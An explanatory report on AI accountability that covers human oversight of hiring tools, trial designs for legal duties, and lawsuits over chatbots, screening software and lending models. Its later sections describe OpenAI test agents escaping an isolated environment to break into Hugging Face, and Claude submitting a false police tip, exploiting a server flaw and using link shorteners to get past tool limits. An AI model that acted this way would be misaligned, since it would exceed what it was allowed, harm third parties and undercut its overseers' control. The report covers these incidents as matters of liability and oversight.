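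The American participants largely copied the AI, while the Europeans in the other experiment mostly ignored it, according to EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024). Neither group reliably told good advice from bad. So a regulator who knows that recruiters often overrule a tool still knows little about whether they correct its mistakes. In the hiring example, the tool rejects 300 people per vacancy, three of them only because of a career gap. If recruiters reversed 5% of rejections at random, they would reinstate 600 people a year over 40 vacancies, but just six or so would be among the 120 rejected solely for a career gap.

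Human review sometimes works. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, mentions child welfare staff who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice. In the researchers' own experiment, though, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Their proposal to test oversight before relying on it seems right, and an employer could do it cheaply by mixing 50 CVs that the tool had wrongly rejected into the ordinary pile and counting how many the recruiters pick out. If they pick out ten, their true detection rate is probably between 11% and 33%, and the employer should look for another safeguard.

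### How to test the duties themselves

These experiments measured marks for emails, trust in imaginary managers and choices between invented candidates. The effect of a legal duty also depends on how companies respond. They may comply, do the minimum, stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't cover them. To find out whether a duty reduces harm, researchers would have to compare what happens to real applicants at similar employers with and without it. Comparing results before and after the duty takes effect isn't enough, because models improve and the job market changes over the same period.

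Regulators could get much closer to a controlled experiment by inspecting employers in random order. Once the EU's high-risk duties apply in December 2027, a national authority could list 1,000 large employers that use hiring tools, inspect a random 500 in the first year, and inspect the rest in the second. During the first year, researchers would send both groups pairs of fictitious applications, identical except that one shows a two-year career gap. They couldn't ask the second group for its data instead, because a request from the regulator would alert those employers.

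Suppose employers invite 25% of applicants without a gap and 20% of those with one, and inspections halve the difference. Detecting that change would take roughly 8,700 pairs of applications in each group (about 35,000 applications in total), and more if employers differ a lot from one another. An experiment of that size would be expensive but feasible. In a study published in 2022, Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies.

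Random inspections would measure the effect of enforcement on top of an existing law. To measure the effect of the duty itself, lawmakers would have to randomize when it starts for different organizations. The EU already sets different start dates for hiring tools and surgical robots, but these have too little in common for a useful comparison. A legislature could instead pick half of, say, 300 city councils at random and require them to do an impact assessment a year before the others. Mexico introduced cash payments for poor families in a similar way in the late 1990s, choosing at random which villages would get them first. Private companies would object more strongly than councils to a burden that their competitors had escaped by luck.

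Shared vendors would complicate either trial. If an inspected employer makes its vendor fix the tool, every other customer benefits, including those in the comparison group, so the trial will understate the effect of the inspections. Choosing vendors at random and inspecting all their customers would avoid this, but the trial would need enough vendors for a meaningful comparison.

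## What lawsuits, enforcement and incidents show about who answers for harm

No regulator has yet run a trial of that kind. Meanwhile, courts and enforcement agencies decide case by case who is responsible for harm, mostly under general laws on negligence, discrimination, defective products and deception. Of the cases in the table, only the one about Air Canada's chatbot has ended in a decision on who was responsible.

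| Case | Built by | Used by | Legal ground | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | Unknown | Air Canada | Negligent misrepresentation | Decision against the deployer |
| Workday's screening tools | Workday | Employers | Employment discrimination | Early rulings against the vendor; no finding of discrimination |
| Character.AI's companion chatbots | Character.AI, allegedly with Google's help | The public | Product liability, negligence and others | Early ruling, then settlements; Character.AI bankrupt |
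| Earnest's lending model | Earnest | Earnest | Consumer protection and fair lending | Settlement |
| OpenAI's escaped test agents | OpenAI | OpenAI | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Allegations |
| Claude's false police tip | Anthropic | Anthropic | No known claim | Company's own report |

### An airline pays for its chatbot's advice

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But Air Canada didn't accept claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt paid about 1,640 Canadian dollars for two flights, and the airline refused a refund.

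*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt, a customer, had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Having the correct information on another page didn't help Air Canada, since customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

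The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (Two slips in the tribunal's addition cost Moffatt $20.)

Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used or how it was tested. The decision therefore leaves open how much testing would count as reasonable care, and an airline with good testing records might do better. The decision also doesn't identify who built the chatbot. Moffatt didn't need to know, and if an outside vendor was at fault, Air Canada would have to recover the money from that vendor under their contract.

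Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called this a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Other courts don't have to follow it. Its main conclusion still seems safe, at least for a company that provides a chatbot to its own customers. Moffatt also had an unusually easy case to prove, with a screenshot of the wrong answer and a published rule to compare it with, whereas a rejected job applicant usually has neither.

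### A vendor as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, 2026, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*). He alleges that its screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*), but he did not sue any of those employers.

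US discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. In July 2024 the federal judge in the case, Rita Lin, allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday's software a traditional part of their own job, rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The maker of a spreadsheet that a recruiter uses to sort applicants would presumably not be an agent, because the spreadsheet doesn't recommend candidates. Lin dismissed a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the agent ruling as a precedent on responsibility for automated systems.

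This was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the court decided only whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it happened. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

In May 2025 Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. In June 2026 the court refused to dismiss further claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), which concern disability discrimination and California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply. The judge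 called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the California-based company to the laws of every other state instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

Suing the vendor makes practical sense for someone in Mobley's position, because a single rejection doesn't prove discrimination and few people could afford to sue 100 employers. If one company's software handled all the applications, its records might show a pattern that no single employer could see. A claim like Mobley's depends on this pooled data, although pooling can hide one employer's disparity in a New York bias audit.

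If he succeeds, the vendor in the hiring example could be liable for the career-gap problem wherever it amounts to discrimination, and the employer would remain liable. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that Workday obtained in 2025 would be a weak defence, since it doesn't certify that any particular tool is fair.

Test results are more relevant. From October 2027, a new Connecticut law will let courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing, though employers won't be able to defend themselves by saying that a tool made the decision, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. That should reward vendors and employers that test their tools and fix the problems they find.

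### From Character.AI to Google

Character.AI let users talk to chatbots that played fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of such conversations. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The founders had developed an earlier chatbot at Google, which rehired them in August 2024 and licensed Character.AI's technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

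Character.AI's chats had carried a reminder that everything the characters said was made up, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas in the conversations. She also wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech.

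Conway let the claims against Google proceed on two grounds. Garcia alleged that Google helped integrate its models into the app, which could make it liable as the maker of a defective component. She also alleged that Google knew about the dangers and still assisted Character.AI. Part of her argument was that Google had thought the founders' earlier chatbot too risky to release, which, if true, would be evidence against it. Google replied that it had never designed or managed the app.

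In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms, so the case won't establish whether Google was liable. The ruling still shows that a court may let such a claim against an upstream supplier past the first stage, at least when the supplier did more than sell general access to a model.

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy. In early December a buyer won the auction for its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, which the court must still approve. The company says the service will continue and the buyer will receive adult users' data but not the accounts or data of users under 18. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats.

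A US bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against the bankrupt company, and the buyer in this kind of sale usually takes the business free of most old claims. People with claims for injuries then share what remains after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. Suppose those take $12 million of the $32 million, and other creditors, including bereaved families, are owed $200 million. Each would receive ten cents on the dollar, so a family with a valid $5 million claim would get $500,000, unless insurance paid more. (Only the $32 million is a real figure.)

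The freeze doesn't usually protect other defendants, so a family that sues now has a much stronger reason to prove Google's involvement than it had when Character.AI could pay. This is the insolvency problem from economic theory, and joint liability solves it only if a solvent company did something wrong.

### Settlements over missing assessments

At least one state has brought a case based largely on a lender's alleged failure to test its model. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell, alleged that Earnest had never tested its lending model for unequal effects on different groups. The model used the average loan default rate among former students of an applicant's college, and she alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest also had to set up regular testing and risk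 assessment.

Massachusetts had no AI act requiring an impact assessment. Campbell relied on consumer protection and fair lending laws, under which the lender's failure to look for problems helped show that it had acted unfairly. No court tested her allegations, but other lenders can read the settlement as a list of what she expects of them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, took a similar approach to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and staff confronted innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl, after false matches. The FTC alleged that the company hadn't assessed the risk of misidentification or checked the system's accuracy before using it. One vendor had stated in its contract that it made no promises about accuracy, and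 the FTC treated this as a reason for Rite Aid to have done its own testing. In the settlement, Rite Aid, which was also bankrupt by then, paid no fine but accepted a five-year ban on using such technology for surveillance.

### California's case against OpenAI

The newest case concerns AI models that their developer hadn't released. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face's investigation suggested that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

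OpenAI accepts the basic facts. It announced the incident on 21 July and published a report in August describing how its models had bypassed the controls. The dispute is about whether it broke the law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI allegedly knew that its models could behave destructively, removed their safeguards for testing, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

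A test has to draw out what a model can do, so removing safeguards isn't careless in itself. But the only protection left is then the isolation of the testing environment, so the case may depend on how carefully OpenAI built and monitored that environment.

The other half of the complaint is about disclosure. OpenAI had told the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. Bonta alleges that this was misleading and that the company broke its own internal policies. He also cites the difference between the more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI told his investigators it had lost control of agents during testing and the 27 it had publicly disclosed. The first number is stronger evidence than most of the complaint because it came from OpenAI. It doesn't prove deception on its own, because that depends on what the company had led people to expect, and the count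 may include trivial incidents alongside serious ones.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. It says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. The first point has some support, because Anthropic had reported similar incidents in July, but a failing isn't necessarily lawful because other labs share it.

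Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The penalties are harder to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. At $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, 80 incidents would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted one violation for every person misled, a million people would mean $5 billion. The public nuisance claim is also uncertain. California cities and counties won with one against makers of lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer.

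At a press conference, Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026). A week later he was still setting out the case in his newsletter (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). It is far too early for a ruling. OpenAI also faces lawsuits from at least eight other states, which allege that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice. Those cases concern a product on the market, so they may reveal more about ordinary providers.

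### Claude's false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where Claude filled in a form and indicated that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

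Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, and published its report two days after that. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it didn't name the organisations in the report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

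*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They told technology companies to prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement, and senior officers met Anthropic's representatives.

Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The second measure is more convincing, because a model without internet access can't send anyone a false tip, however it behaves.

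Anthropic describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. That seems accurate for the false tip, though only because a spam filter on the police site stopped it. Anthropic does deserve credit for publishing incidents that few outsiders would have found. California's SB 53 probably didn't require it to report the tip, since the law uses the term "critical safety incident" only for far more serious events.

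In the hiring example, the career-gap problem goes unnoticed because four parties each hold some of the facts. In Anthropic's case, one company built the model, set the task, ran it and had access to the records, yet it still took weeks to notice the problem. Putting all the knowledge and control in one company doesn't ensure that anybody checks. An earlier incident, which Anthropic disclosed in July, is closer to the usual pattern of divided responsibility. Some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that, according to the company, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

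The FTC is now using its general powers to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena does not mean the FTC has found either company at fault.

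### Whom claimants can reach

Moffatt sued the deployer, Mobley sued the vendor, and Garcia sued both the app's maker and the company behind some of its technology. Each pursued a company whose conduct they could describe and which could afford to pay at the time, rather than starting from a theory about who should bear responsibility. In the hiring example, a rejected applicant would probably start with the employer, because she knows its name.

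A company's attempt to blame its AI system failed in the only such case that has been decided, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta is clearly prepared to oppose that defense. Blaming another company is a stronger defense, since Workday can still argue at trial that its customers made the hiring decisions.

Risk assessments matter in these cases mainly as evidence. Earnest and Rite Aid faced enforcement partly because they allegedly had none, Garcia tried to use Google's caution to prove what it knew, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of falling short of the safeguards it described. The two settlements over missing tests make it risky for deployers to assess and promise less in order to leave less evidence. That strategy may be less risky for a distant supplier, whose liability can depend on what it actually knew.

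### The harms that never reach a court

These cases are a tiny, unrepresentative sample of harms. Suppose 1,000 people miss out on an interview because of a faulty hiring tool. If 2% of them find out that software was responsible, 20 people know. If a tenth of those sue, there are two lawsuits, and if 70% of lawsuits settle, the chance that any court decides who was at fault is at most 60%. More plausible rates of discovery would make that chance lower. Cases about chatbots are over-represented because users can save the conversation, and cases about deaths because families and lawyers will pursue them for years.

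The legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that when both sides of a dispute can predict the result, they tend to settle, which leaves courts with the doubtful cases. We therefore learn little about how often companies are at fault by counting wins and losses in court. We learn even less from settlements whose terms are secret. For example, the next supplier in Google's position can't tell whether the Character.AI families received a great deal from Google or almost nothing.

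Mobley's lawsuit could produce better evidence than the others if it continues. His lawyers can demand data on how one vendor's software treated applicants at many employers, which no New York audit has shown. If Workday settles first, most of that data will probably stay private.
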